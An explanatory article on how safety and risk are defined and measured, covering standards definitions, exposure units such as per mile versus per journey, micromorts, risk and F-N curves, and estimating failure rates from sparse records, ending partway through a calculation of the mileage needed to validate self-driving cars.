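# Safety as a matter of degree: measuring risk and deciding what to call safe

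## Absolute safety, relative safety and risk

Safety is protection from harm. Engineers, regulators and risk managers mostly treat it as a matter of degree that depends on how likely harm is, how bad it would be, and how well both are known. When they call something simply "safe", they have decided that the remaining risk is low enough.

Suppose a driver asks the county engineer whether an old road bridge is safe. The driver may want to know how likely the bridge is to collapse in the next year, which the engineer might put at 1 in 100,000. Or the driver may want to know whether that probability is low enough to keep the bridge open. Two people can agree on the probability and still disagree about closing the bridge. They can also agree to keep it open while one of them thinks the engineer's figure is ten times too low. Better inspection might resolve a disagreement about the figure, but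 measurement alone cannot determine how much danger drivers should have to accept.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, is advice from two international standards bodies to people who draft safety standards. It distinguishes "risk analysis", which is finding the hazards and estimating the risk, from "risk evaluation", which is determining whether that risk is more than people should tolerate.

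### The basic terms

*Harm* is the unwanted outcome that someone is counting, such as a death on the bridge. Guide 51 limits the word to injury and to damage to health, property or the environment, while an investor would count a loss of money. A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, however likely or unlikely it is to cause any. A corroded cable is a hazard even on a bridge that nobody crosses. *Probability* is how likely an outcome is, on a scale from 0 to 1, as in the engineer's 1 in 100,000 per year.

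The *risk* of an activity is the combination of its possible harms and their probabilities. For the bridge, this might include a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a collapse that kills twenty people. According to ISO/IEC, the probability of harm depends on whether people are exposed to the hazard, whether the dangerous event happens, and whether they can then avoid or limit the harm. The county can reduce exposure by keeping traffic off the bridge in high winds, make a collapse less likely by replacing the cable, or help drivers avoid harm by installing a sensor that turns the lights red when the deck starts to sag.

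*Expected harm* boils a risk down to one number. Multiply the size of each possible harm, x, by its probability, p, and add up the results:

expected harm = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + …

Suppose people could be killed on the bridge in two ways. A collapse has a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 and would kill twenty, which contributes 0.0002 expected deaths a year. Falling masonry has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 and would kill one, which contributes 0.001. The total expected harm is 0.0012 deaths a year, or about one death every 830 years. Five sixths of it comes from the masonry, so spending the whole repair budget on the cables would leave most of the expected harm in place. However, expected harm does not distinguish between a 1 in 100,000 chance of twenty deaths and a 1 in 5,000 chance of one.

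Guide 51 defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity but doesn't specify how to combine them, and not everyone multiplies them. Many firms use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side (from "frequent" to "improbable") and severity along the other (from "catastrophic" to "minimal"). The safety engineers Fred Manuele and Bruce Main describe one in *On Acceptable Risk*, an article in the workplace safety trade magazine EHS Today. Each cell of the grid holds a rating of high, serious, moderate or low, which managers use to decide how urgently to act.

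*Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge and could in principle be reduced. An example is not knowing how far rust has spread inside a casing that nobody has opened. The uncertainty in rolling a fair die is different, because the odds are already known exactly. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) argued that dice and coins are about the only clear cases of known probabilities. Almost every real decision, he argued, involves some epistemic uncertainty, even when an expert has supplied an exact figure, since experts have been wrong before. Hansson added that for a layperson, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the larger part of the danger.

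Risk and uncertainty can each exist without the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), a person does not know whether the grass snake is poisonous. She is uncertain, but she runs no risk of poisoning because the snake has no poison. For a bridge, the worrying case is the opposite one, in which the engineer is confident but a cable is rotten. Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, rejected the traditional definition of safety as the inverse of risk because every evaluation of risk is an estimate, and a definition based only on the estimated level ignores how much the estimator does not know. On Möller's view, two bridges with the same estimated risk of 1 in 100,000 are not equally safe if one estimate is based on decades of inspections and the other is a guess.

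### Five meanings of "risk"

Not all writers on safety use "risk" in this sense. Hansson listed five common technical meanings and illustrated each with smoking.

| What "risk" means | Smoking example | Plainer term |
|---|---|---|
| An unwanted event that may or may not occur | Lung cancer is one of the major risks for smokers | Harm |
| The cause of such an event | Smoking is the biggest health risk in industrialized countries | Hazard |
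| The probability of such an event | The risk that smoking shortens a smoker's life may be as high as 50% | Probability |
| The statistical expectation value of such events | The total risk from smoking is higher than from any other cause that risk analysts have studied | Expected harm |
| The fact that a decision-maker knows the probabilities | Whether to smoke is a "decision under risk" | Known probabilities |

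According to Hansson, engineers mostly use "risk" to mean either the probability or the expected harm, and professional risk analysts normally use it to mean the expected harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the analysts' usage to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an influential American study of nuclear accidents, and notes that some analysts now regard it as the only correct usage.

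People can talk past each other because they use "risk" in different senses. A resident near a planned nuclear plant, thinking of a meltdown, says that the risk is enormous. An analyst replies that it is smaller than the risk from a coal plant, referring to expected deaths. Both can be right, but studies of "risk perception" commonly treat expected harm as the "objective risk" and compare people's answers with it, so a resident who was thinking about the size of the worst accident is counted as wrong. Decision theorists use "risk" in another sense, which requires known probabilities. If an engineer calls an untried design risky because nobody knows how it will behave, a decision theorist would call that "uncertainty" rather than risk.

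### Absolute safety

Under the strictest definition, which some professionals hold to, a thing is safe only if no harm can come from it. Manuele and Main describe a hazard analysis course where safety practitioners insisted that zero risk was the legitimate goal for a workplace, and the instructor could not persuade them otherwise. At a conference, when a speaker named "acceptable risk" as his company's aim, listeners wanted to know to whom it was acceptable. That is a fair question, and anyone who uses a relative definition of safety has to answer it.

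Almost nothing meets the zero-risk definition, though. Manuele and Main quote the reply of William Lowrance, whose book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976) shaped much of the later discussion: "There are degrees of risk, and consequently there are degrees of safety." If "safe" means that harm is impossible, then a new bridge and a bridge with half its cables gone are both unsafe, and the word doesn't help anyone choose between them. Absolute safety against one harm is sometimes possible. A factory can eliminate a source of fire by replacing its flammable materials with ones that cannot burn. But the substitute may be toxic, and Guide 51 warns drafters to check that a measure against one risk does not create another intolerable one.

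Observation alone also cannot establish that a risk is zero. Hansson imagined three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five of the 1,000 people exposed to it. The first causes a liver cancer that hardly ever occurs otherwise, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the rate of leukemia from 1.0% to 1.5%. Statisticians can detect this increase, but nobody can tell which patients got leukemia from the chemical. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%, which means 105 cases instead of the expected 100. Chance alone commonly changes such a count by nine or ten, so a study of these people could not detect the five extra cases.

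In 1980, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a new workplace limit on benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted concentration in air from 10 parts per million to 1, without finding that 10 parts per million had ever caused leukemia. Its policy for any carcinogen was to presume that no level is safe, absent clear proof of one, and to set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go. Justice Stevens, in an opinion that three other justices joined in this part, wrote that "safe" is not the equivalent of "risk-free", and that OSHA must find that a workplace poses a significant risk before setting a limit.

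Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote for a different reason. He thought Congress had given OSHA no indication of where on "the continuum of relative safety" to put the limit for substances like benzene. His complaint was about one statute, but any relative definition of safety raises the same problem, because somebody has to decide how much risk still counts as safe.

### Safety as acceptable risk

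Lowrance defined a thing as safe if its risks are "judged to be acceptable". He separated measuring risk, which is work for scientists, from judging safety, which falls to the public or its representatives. These correspond to the fact and the verdict in the bridge example. The problem with this definition is that people can judge risks acceptable without understanding them.

Tutorialspoint's *Responsibility for Safety*, a teaching page on engineering ethics, describes a shopper who buys an unbranded electric dryer without a guarantee at a local market. The shopper thinks it is harmless, but it later gives a severe shock. Under Lowrance's definition, the dryer was safe at the time of purchase because the buyer judged its risks acceptable, and it became unsafe when the buyer's opinion changed, although the dryer itself had not. The definition also fails when people overestimate a risk. If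 a scare persuades them that cola is a major cause of cancer, cola by this definition becomes unsafe as soon as they believe this. And a product is neither safe nor unsafe for a group that has never thought about it.

In their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger amended the definition so that a thing is safe if reasonable people who fully knew its risks, and who judged by their settled values, would find those risks acceptable. Requiring full knowledge resolves the cases of the dryer and the cola. A shopper who knew about the dryer's fault, for example, would not buy it. The change from "do judge" to "would judge" covers products that nobody has thought about, and the appeal to reasonable people and settled values excludes judgments made in a panic or on a dare.

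The amendment has a price, which is that nobody ever has full knowledge of a risk. To call the bridge safe is now to predict what well-informed people would accept, and the prediction can be false. That looks like a gain. The county engineer ought to be able to call the bridge safe in all sincerity and be wrong, and Lowrance's wording, taken literally, leaves little room for that. (Lowrance did put measurement before judgment, so the dryer tells more against his sentence than against his method.)

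The definition in international standards has stayed close to Lowrance's. The first edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51 defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and the second, of 1999, shortened this to "freedom from unacceptable risk". The current third edition, published in April 2014, has "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A tolerable risk is one "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". The change from "unacceptable" to "not tolerable" alters little, because a note in the guide treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms.

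The guide makes society the judge of what risk is tolerable, whereas Martin and Schinzinger use a well-informed reasonable person. On its own, the guide's definition is open to the objection raised by the dryer example, since a society can accept a risk it has misunderstood. The guide's procedure largely addresses this by requiring the drafter or manufacturer to identify the likely users, the intended use, the foreseeable misuse and each hazard, from installation to disposal, before anyone evaluates a risk. ISO/IEC also call for a review of the tolerable level as technology and knowledge improve. An unchanged product can therefore stop being safe because something better has become affordable.

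Some industries have their own definitions of safety. In aviation, according to slides by Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, safety is the state in which risks are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level". Carmakers speak of the "absence of unreasonable risk". In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, considers the carmakers' definition too weak. He reads it as "not dangerous enough to be recalled", and compares it to calling food non-toxic when one wants to know whether it is edible.

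None of these formulas contains a number, and firms that would all accept them tolerate very different levels of risk. Manuele and Main, in EHS Today, describe a light-assembly company that must reduce the risk from any hazard that could cause an injury needing more than first aid. A metal fabricator in the same article tolerates a 25 to 50 percent probability of an injury serious enough to go into the official records. The article does not give the period this probability covers, and without one the figure means very little. A further objection to defining safety by acceptance is that people sometimes accept a risk for what they gain, without thinking the activity safe.

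### The steps of a judgment

Guide 51's procedure is to identify users and hazards, estimate and evaluate the risk, and reduce it until it is tolerable. It has no separate step for the possibility that the estimate is wrong. An example of Hansson's suggests why there should be one. A man opens a revolver, checks it carefully and finds it empty. He can reasonably say he knows it is unloaded. Then somebody points it at his head and asks whether to pull the trigger, and he says no. His evidence hasn't changed, but a mistake would now kill him, so he reasonably goes back to treating the empty chamber as merely probable. How much doubt a person may ignore depends on the stakes, so value judgments are involved even before anyone decides whether the risk is tolerable.

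For the bridge, a judgment of safety then takes five steps:

1. Say what is counted: deaths only or injuries as well, drivers only or also people walking underneath, per crossing or per year.
2. Estimate the risk, from the record of similar bridges or, if too few of them have ever collapsed, from an analysis of how the parts could fail.
3. Allow for error in the estimate, including the rust that nobody has seen.
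4. Decide whether the result falls below the risk limit, the level above which the county will not call the bridge safe or will not let traffic use it.
5. Report the verdict together with the figure and the limit behind it, so that a driver who hears "safe" does not take it as a promise that the bridge cannot fall.

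## Choosing which harm to count, and per unit of what

Before estimating how safe something is, an analyst has to decide which harm to count, to whom, per unit of what activity and over what period. Without those choices, a degree of safety is undefined, just as a speed is undefined without a unit of time. Two analysts who choose differently can use the same accident records and still rank two activities, or two years, in opposite orders.

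### Which harm, and to whom

Whether airline travel became safer between 2024 and 2025 depends on which harm is counted. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, reported in July 2026 that accidents fell from 2.6 to 2.2 per million departures, and the number of fatal accidents from ten to four. But deaths rose from 65 to 78 per billion passengers, mostly because a single crash killed 260 people. The number of fatal accidents also depends on who counts them. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted eight in 2025, up from seven, according to AviationPros' *How safe is air travel really*, a Seattle Times article of May 2026. The two bodies must be counting different events, since ICAO recorded 85 accidents of all kinds that year and IATA 51, on about the same number of flights.

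On British roads, too, the trend depends on which harm is counted. Deaths fell by 3% in 2025 while deaths and serious injuries together rose by 4%, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain provisional results 2025*. The choice of harm also affects whether walking or cycling looks more dangerous. *UK road safety*, a page by the road safety charity Brake, gives 24 deaths per billion miles for pedestrians and 22 for cyclists, which makes walking look marginally worse. For serious injuries the rates are 385 and 1,173, so cycling is about three times as bad. Combining the two harms into a single score requires deciding how many serious injuries are as bad as one death. Cycling comes out worse unless the answer is several hundred.

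Barnett (2007), in *Measure for Measure*, compared nine measures of airline safety then in use and argued for counting deaths, because passengers fear death most. Counting all accidents is a poor substitute, because it gives a crash that kills everyone on board the same weight as an accident like Air Canada's in 1983, when a jet ran out of fuel at cruising altitude and its pilots landed it on an abandoned airstrip with some minor injuries. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents on domestic U.S. jets more than doubled, while accidents that killed over half the passengers fell by a factor of eight.

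The analyst must also decide whose harm counts. Railways sometimes sort people into passengers, employees, people crossing the line, trespassers and everyone else, according to *The Words of Risk Analysis*, a set of lecture slides by Haugen and Rausand. If the masonry on the county's bridge can only hit people walking underneath, an engineer who counts only drivers leaves out most of the expected deaths. The choice also affects road statistics. The cycling news site road.cc reported from the 2025 figures that in British collisions involving a car, 54% of the people who died were in the car, whereas in collisions involving a bicycle, 92% were the cyclists themselves. Counting only each vehicle's own users therefore misses 46% of the deaths in collisions with cars but only 8% of those in collisions with bicycles.

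### Per mile, per hour or per journey

*Exposure* is the unit over which someone counts risk, such as a mile, an hour, a journey or a year. Road Safety GB's *Drop in road fatalities in 2025 welcome* reports that 638 car occupants and 384 motorcyclists died on British roads in 2025. More people die in cars per year, but motorcycling is about sixty times as deadly per mile, with 128 deaths per billion miles against 2 in Brake's figures. A health minister might care more about deaths per year, while someone about to buy a motorcycle should care about deaths per mile.

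The most familiar argument about exposure compares flying with driving. Mihhail Berezovski, a mathematician at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, made the comparison using American data from 2016 to 2025. His center receives money from Boeing, which the university says took no part in the study. AviationPros gives his rates as 1.1 deaths per 100 billion miles on commercial flights and 6.9 per billion miles in cars and other light vehicles. AvGeekery's *Embry-Riddle Aviation Safety Study Puts Viral Flying Fears Into Perspective* adds that one passenger died for every 97 million boardings. In the table, the hourly rates and the rate for a car journey are rough conversions of these figures, assuming average speeds of 450 miles per hour for planes and 30 for cars, and a drive of ten miles.

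| Deaths in the U.S. per billion | Commercial flight | Car or light truck | Driving compared with flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger-kilometers | 0.007 | 4.3 | about 630 times as deadly |
| Passenger-hours | about 5 | about 210 | about 40 times |
| Journeys | about 10 | about 70 | about 7 times |

Flying is safer in every row, but its advantage shrinks from a factor of 630 to a factor of 7. The advantage disappears for a drive of about a mile and a half, which carries about the same risk as one boarding. In an often-quoted British table for 1990–2000, flying was about sixty times safer than driving per kilometer but about three times more dangerous per journey. American airlines have since become too safe for that reversal to hold against a ten-mile drive. Worldwide, ICAO reported 78 deaths per billion passengers in 2025, slightly above the American rate for a ten-mile drive. The 2025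 rate was not unusual, since MIT News' *Study* gives one death per 13.7 million boardings for 2018–2022, or 73 per billion.

The rows differ so much because the danger of a flight hardly depends on its length. Barnett looked at the fifteen scheduled domestic jet flights in the U.S. that ended in fatal accidents between 1987 and 2006. The emergency began at cruising altitude in only one of them. The rest went wrong during takeoff and climb or during descent and landing, which every flight has. A trip from Montreal to Vancouver with stops in Toronto and Calgary is therefore about three times as risky as the nonstop flight, although the distance is nearly the same. A rate per mile doesn't reflect this, so an airline can look safer just by switching to longer routes.

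The danger of driving does grow with distance, so the single factor of 630 is misleading for a traveler choosing between driving and flying. By Berezovski's figures, driving 300 miles is about 200 times as deadly as flying there, and driving 2,500 miles about 1,700 times. For a traveler who lives twenty miles from the airport, the drive there is about thirteen times as dangerous as the flight.

For a fixed destination, then, whole trips are the useful thing to compare. Hours make more sense when the alternative is staying at home, and the article *Travel Safety* argues for deaths per passenger-hour as the general measure. Vehicle-miles are harder to defend. *Is driving really safer than flying?* (jefftk, 2012) discusses a comparison that put airlines at 15.7 deaths per billion vehicle-miles and driving at 14.7. Airlines looked more dangerous only because the figures ignored how many passengers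 share each mile of a flight. A person's risk depends on the miles that person travels, so the rate should be per passenger-mile.

Barnett's own preference was the chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight, which he called the Q-statistic. If N is the number of flights and x is the fraction of a flight's passengers who die, then

Q = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

For nearly all flights, x, the fraction of passengers killed, is zero. A crash with no survivors adds 1 to the sum, whether the plane carried 40 people or 120. When a Nigerian jet crashed in 1991, four passengers died and 44 survived, so that accident adds only 4/48, or about 0.08. By this measure, the risk on domestic jets in developed countries fell from 1 in 1 million in the 1960s to 1 in 70 million in 2000–2006. Q is useful to a passenger, but it would be a bad measure for planning emergency services near an airport because it discards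 the number of dead.

The period over which harm is counted matters too. Suppose an operation carries a one-time 1 in 1,000 chance of death, and the alternative is a drug that carries a 1 in 10,000 chance every year. The operation is ten times as dangerous over the first year, but over fifty years the drug's risk adds up to about 1 in 200, five times that of the operation. The period also has to be long enough to include harms that appear slowly. Haugen and Rausand give the example of cancers from a nuclear accident, which can kill long after the event.

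### Micromorts

Risks of death per mile or per journey are decimals with many zeros, which makes them awkward to compare. Ronald Howard, a pioneer of decision analysis, introduced the *micromort*, a one-in-a-million chance of death, to make such comparisons easier. The table converts Berezovski and Brake's rates to micromorts.

| Activity | Exposure that adds one micromort |
|---|---|
| Commercial flight, U.S. | 97 boardings |
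| Car or light truck, U.S. | 145 miles |
| Car, Great Britain | about 500 miles |
| Bicycle, Great Britain | 45 miles |
| Walking, Great Britain | 42 miles |
| Motorcycle, Great Britain | 8 miles |

The British car figure comes from a rate rounded to a single digit, so the true distance could be anywhere from 400 to 670 miles. Micromorts can also express the risk of a single event. AvGeekery reports that a day's skiing is about 73 times as risky as a boarding and a marathon about 200 times, which makes them roughly 0.75 and 2 micromorts. Climbing Everest, at a million times the risk of a boarding, is about 10,000 micromorts, or a 1% chance of death.

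Small risks measured in micromorts can be added, so a skier who drives 145 miles to the slopes has taken on about 1.75 micromorts by the end of the day. But the total still depends on earlier choices about what to measure. It leaves out injuries, and it uses an average over everyone who does the activity. That average hides the difference between a sober driver on an empty motorway, who takes on less than a micromort in 145 miles, and a drunk driver, who takes on far more.

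### Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve

A micromort measures one person's chance of one outcome. Most hazards can do harm in several ways, some much worse than others. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk analysis is an answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each way of going wrong then yields a triplet (s, p, x), in which s describes the scenario, p is its probability and x is the damage. They defined the risk as the complete set of triplets:

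R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

An analyst can turn the set into a curve by listing the scenarios from least to most harmful, then adding up the probabilities from the bottom row. The table does this for the county's bridge, with a third scenario in which a truck breaks through the parapet and three people die.

| Scenario (s) | Probability per year (p) | Deaths (x) | Probability per year of at least x deaths |
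|---|---|---|---|
| Falling masonry | 0.001 | 1 | 0.00111 |
| Truck through the parapet | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.00011 |
| Collapse | 0.00001 | 20 | 0.00001 |

In the last column, the bottom row is the probability of a collapse, because only a collapse would kill as many as twenty people. The middle row is the probability of a collapse plus that of a parapet failure, because either would kill at least three. The top row is the sum of all three probabilities. They can be added because the scenarios do not overlap, a condition that Kaplan and Garrick set.

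Plotting the last column against the number of deaths gives a staircase that descends to the right. Its height is 0.00111 up to one death, 0.00011 up to three, 0.00001 up to twenty, and zero after that. Real collapses come in many sizes, so Kaplan and Garrick treated the staircase as an approximation to a smooth *risk curve*. The height of the curve's left end is the probability of any harm at all, and its right end marks the worst harm possible. (They also added a row for scenarios that nobody has thought of, to allow for error.) With two kinds of harm, the curve becomes a surface. Their example is a trainload of spent nuclear fuel, for which a table gives the probability that at least N people each receive a radiation dose of at least D.

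In "On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" (1981), Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence, and preferred probability "and" consequence. Consider two chemical stores. Each year the first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills one person, and the second has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that kills 100. Multiplying gives 0.001 expected deaths a year for both. A risk curve plots the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least a given number of people. The first store's curve is a level line at a height of 0.001 that stops at one death, while the second's is a hundred times lower and extends to 100 deaths. The area under a risk curve is the expected harm, which is 0.001 for both stores. Reporting only this average leaves out the shape of the curve, which shows whether the harm comes from smaller, more frequent accidents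 or larger, rarer ones.

The shape of the risk curve matters to the people nearby. Over forty years, the first store has about a 4% chance of killing someone and the second about 0.04%, so the second store's manager will almost certainly retire without having had a fatal accident. But an accident at the second store would send a hundred casualties to the local hospital at once. The second store is therefore more likely to kill at least ten people, even though the first is more likely to kill anyone at all. Kaplan and Garrick said that when two curves cross like this, neither risk is simply larger than the other.

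Sometimes the average is still the right number to use. Suppose a regulator with a fixed budget oversees 100,000 stores and wants to save as many lives as possible, counting each life equally however many others are lost with it. If all the stores are of the first kind, about 100 people die each year, give or take ten. If all are of the second kind, more than a third of years pass without an accident and some years bring two or three. In both cases, about 10,000 people die over a century. A repair that halves the probability of an accident saves as many lives on average in either case, so the regulator should be willing to pay the same for it. This reasoning holds only if accidents are independent and the regulator can survive the bad years. A company that one accident would bankrupt can't count on good years to make up for it, and neither can an investor who might lose everything.

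As a compromise, Kaplan and Garrick allowed for giving large accidents extra weight before averaging, which produces a single figure that can rank the two stores. They warned that this still loses a great deal of information. The choice of weights also largely determines the ranking.

### Individual and societal risk

Expected deaths also don't show how the risk is distributed. *Individual risk* is the probability of harm to one identified or typical person over a stated exposure. Suppose 100,000 people live around a factory and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying in an accident there. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 a year. It is also 0.1 a year at a factory that endangers only one worker, whose chance of dying is one in ten each year. That worker will more likely than not be dead within seven years, while a neighbor of the first factory who stays for eighty years runs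 a total risk of about 1 in 12,500. Few people would call the worker's job safe, regardless of whether they thought the division of risk was fair.

*Societal risk* is the probability of accidents that harm many people at once, and individual risk does not determine it. The neighbors' one-in-a-million risk could come from small leaks, about one every ten years, that each kill one person. It could also come from an explosion that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year and would kill all 100,000 of them. Each neighbor's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases, but only the explosion poses a societal risk.

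Safety engineers use an *F-N curve* to show the difference. It plots F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N. It is in effect Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with deaths as the harm and frequency in place of probability. Haugen and Rausand note that the two numbers are nearly equal when the frequency is below about 0.01 a year, so the substitution makes little difference for rare events. The factory with the leaks has an F of 0.1 at N = 1 and zero from N = 2 onward. The factory that could explode has an F of one in a million from N = 1 to N = 100,000. Engineers normally draw both axes on logarithmic scales, because on an ordinary chart the second line would be indistinguishable from the horizontal axis. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used such a chart to compare man-made disasters, including air crashes and dam failures.

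Accident records give points on the curve directly. In ICAO's count for 2025, four accidents killed at least one person, so F(1) was 4. One of them killed 260 people. The other three killed 127 in total, so none killed more than 125, and F was 1 for every N from 126 to 260. Adding up F over all values of N gives the expected deaths per year. For the bridge, F is 0.00111 for one value of N, 0.00011 for two and 0.00001 for seventeen, so the sum is 0.0015. Multiplying each scenario's deaths by its probability and adding the results gives the same total.

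An F-N curve depends on how many facilities the analyst includes. Ten identical factories plotted together have a curve ten times as high as one factory's, though no neighbor is in more danger. The curve also doesn't show who bears the risk. The factory that puts one worker at high risk and the factory with occasional leaks among 100,000 neighbors both have an F of 0.1 at N = 1 and zero at higher N. An analyst needs individual risk to tell them apart.

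## Estimating risk from a record of failures

The simplest way to estimate how often something fails is to count the failures and divide by the exposure. If two of a county's 500 bridges have collapsed in the past 40 years, that is two collapses in 20,000 bridge-years, or a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 per bridge. If none has collapsed, the same division gives zero, which nobody should believe. The usual margin of error would also be zero, because its formula breaks down when there have been no failures, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*.

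### The rule of three

A clean record does still rule out high failure rates. Suppose each of n independent trials has the same unknown probability p of failure. The chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. An assessor can therefore look for the value of p at which a clean record would have been a 1 in 20 fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

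p ≈ 3/n

If no failures occur in *n* trials, the *rule of three* puts the *upper bound* on the failure rate at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The upper bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the data at that confidence level. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death has shown only that the death rate is probably below 5%. The approximation is good from about 30 trials, where it gives 10% and the exact answer is 9.5%.

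For the county's bridges, 20,000 bridge-years without a collapse give an upper bound of about 1 in 6,700 on a bridge's annual risk of collapse. Supporting the engineer's estimate of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 bridge-years without a collapse, which is 600 years of records for 500 bridges.

The bound is deliberately pessimistic, so it is a poor best guess, and combining several bounds increases the pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. Suppose a machine has ten parts, each of which has passed 100 tests. The rule gives a bound of 3% for each part, and these add up to 30% for the machine. But if the parts' failure rates really added up to 30%, at least one part would almost certainly have failed in testing. The correct bound for the whole machine is still about 3%.

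### A few failures, and prior belief

When there have been some failures, the *Poisson distribution* takes over. If failures happen independently at a constant average rate λ, the probability of seeing exactly x of them over an exposure t is

P(x) = e^(−λt) (λt)ˣ / x!

With x = 0, this probability is e^(−λt), and setting it to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/t, which is the rule of three again. For larger x, the upper bound is the rate at which the chance of x or fewer failures is 5%.

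| Failures seen | Best estimate of the rate | 95% upper bound | Bound divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0/t | – |
| 1 | 1/t | 4.7/t | 4.7 |
| 2 | 2/t | 6.3/t | 3.1 |
| 5 | 5/t | 10.5/t | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10/t | 17.0/t | 1.7 |
| 100 | 100/t | 118/t | 1.2 |

The last column depends only on the number of failures. An assessor who wants to know a failure rate to within 20% needs to see about a hundred failures, which takes longer for a safer system.

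None of this uses what the assessor knew before the count began. A Bayesian assessor starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible rates, and updates it with the data. The convenient choice here is a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/b. After x failures over an exposure t, it becomes another gamma distribution with parameters a + x and b + t, so the expected rate is now

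(a + x) / (b + t)

The prior works like a failures seen over an earlier exposure b. Suppose experience elsewhere leads the engineer to start with a = 1 and b = 50,000 bridge-years, an expected rate of 1 in 50,000. Another 20,000 clean bridge-years lower it to 1 in 70,000, whereas two collapses would raise it to about 1 in 23,000. With a = 1 and no failures, the 95% bound becomes 3/(b + t), sometimes called the Bayesian rule of three. (In a published comment on Winkler and colleagues' paper, Browne noted that simply adding 1.7 to n brings the ordinary rule within about 1% of the exact bound, even for three trials.)

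The gamma prior also gives the chance that a system will survive some further time. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked this out for a program that has run for time t without failing. An observer with no idea how reliable it is might treat every failure rate as equally likely, which amounts to a = 1 and b = 0. The probability that the program survives a further time s is then

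t / (t + s)

Under this prior, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, but only a 1 in 11 chance of running for another 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini admitted that the prior is unrealistic, since hardly anyone thinks a thousand failures an hour is as plausible as one a year. But they argued that choosing a different prior to represent ignorance would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

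### Software that must almost never fail

In aviation, the target for catastrophic failures is less than one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that flight-control software meets this target takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

Running many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough when failures are very rare. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Ten copies would take about 114,000 years on average to produce a single failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, added that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

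Programmers usually fix each bug as it appears, and *reliability growth models* extrapolate from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running. For the other programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find.

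The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and matters less once fixed. Littlewood and Strigini reported data from tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the system had run for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures, for 70 times. They also cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

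Trust in the developers and their methods can make up for missing evidence only if that trust is itself justified. Littlewood and Strigini considered a program that must have an even chance of surviving a million hours and that had passed a test of 1,000. They looked for a gamma prior that would justify accepting it. One such prior, with a = 0.11 and b = 837, already gives the program a 46% chance of surviving a million hours before the test, and the test raises this to 50%. Nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior, and Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence that any method of writing software deserved so much trust.

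In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible. The value of these tests depends on whether the simulation resembles real use and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. They also complained that people kept crediting them with a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per use. They had set no such limit, because it depends on the system and the testing budget. But British nuclear guidelines did use that figure as the best that an assessor could assume for safety-critical software. Thirty thousand trials without a failure are enough to support it, which is feasible for a shutdown system that can be tested on simulated emergencies.

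### How many miles are enough for a self-driving car

Road deaths are far more common than the failures aviation worries about, so counting ought to work better for cars. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in 2013. For a fleet of self-driving cars to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, it needs

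n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

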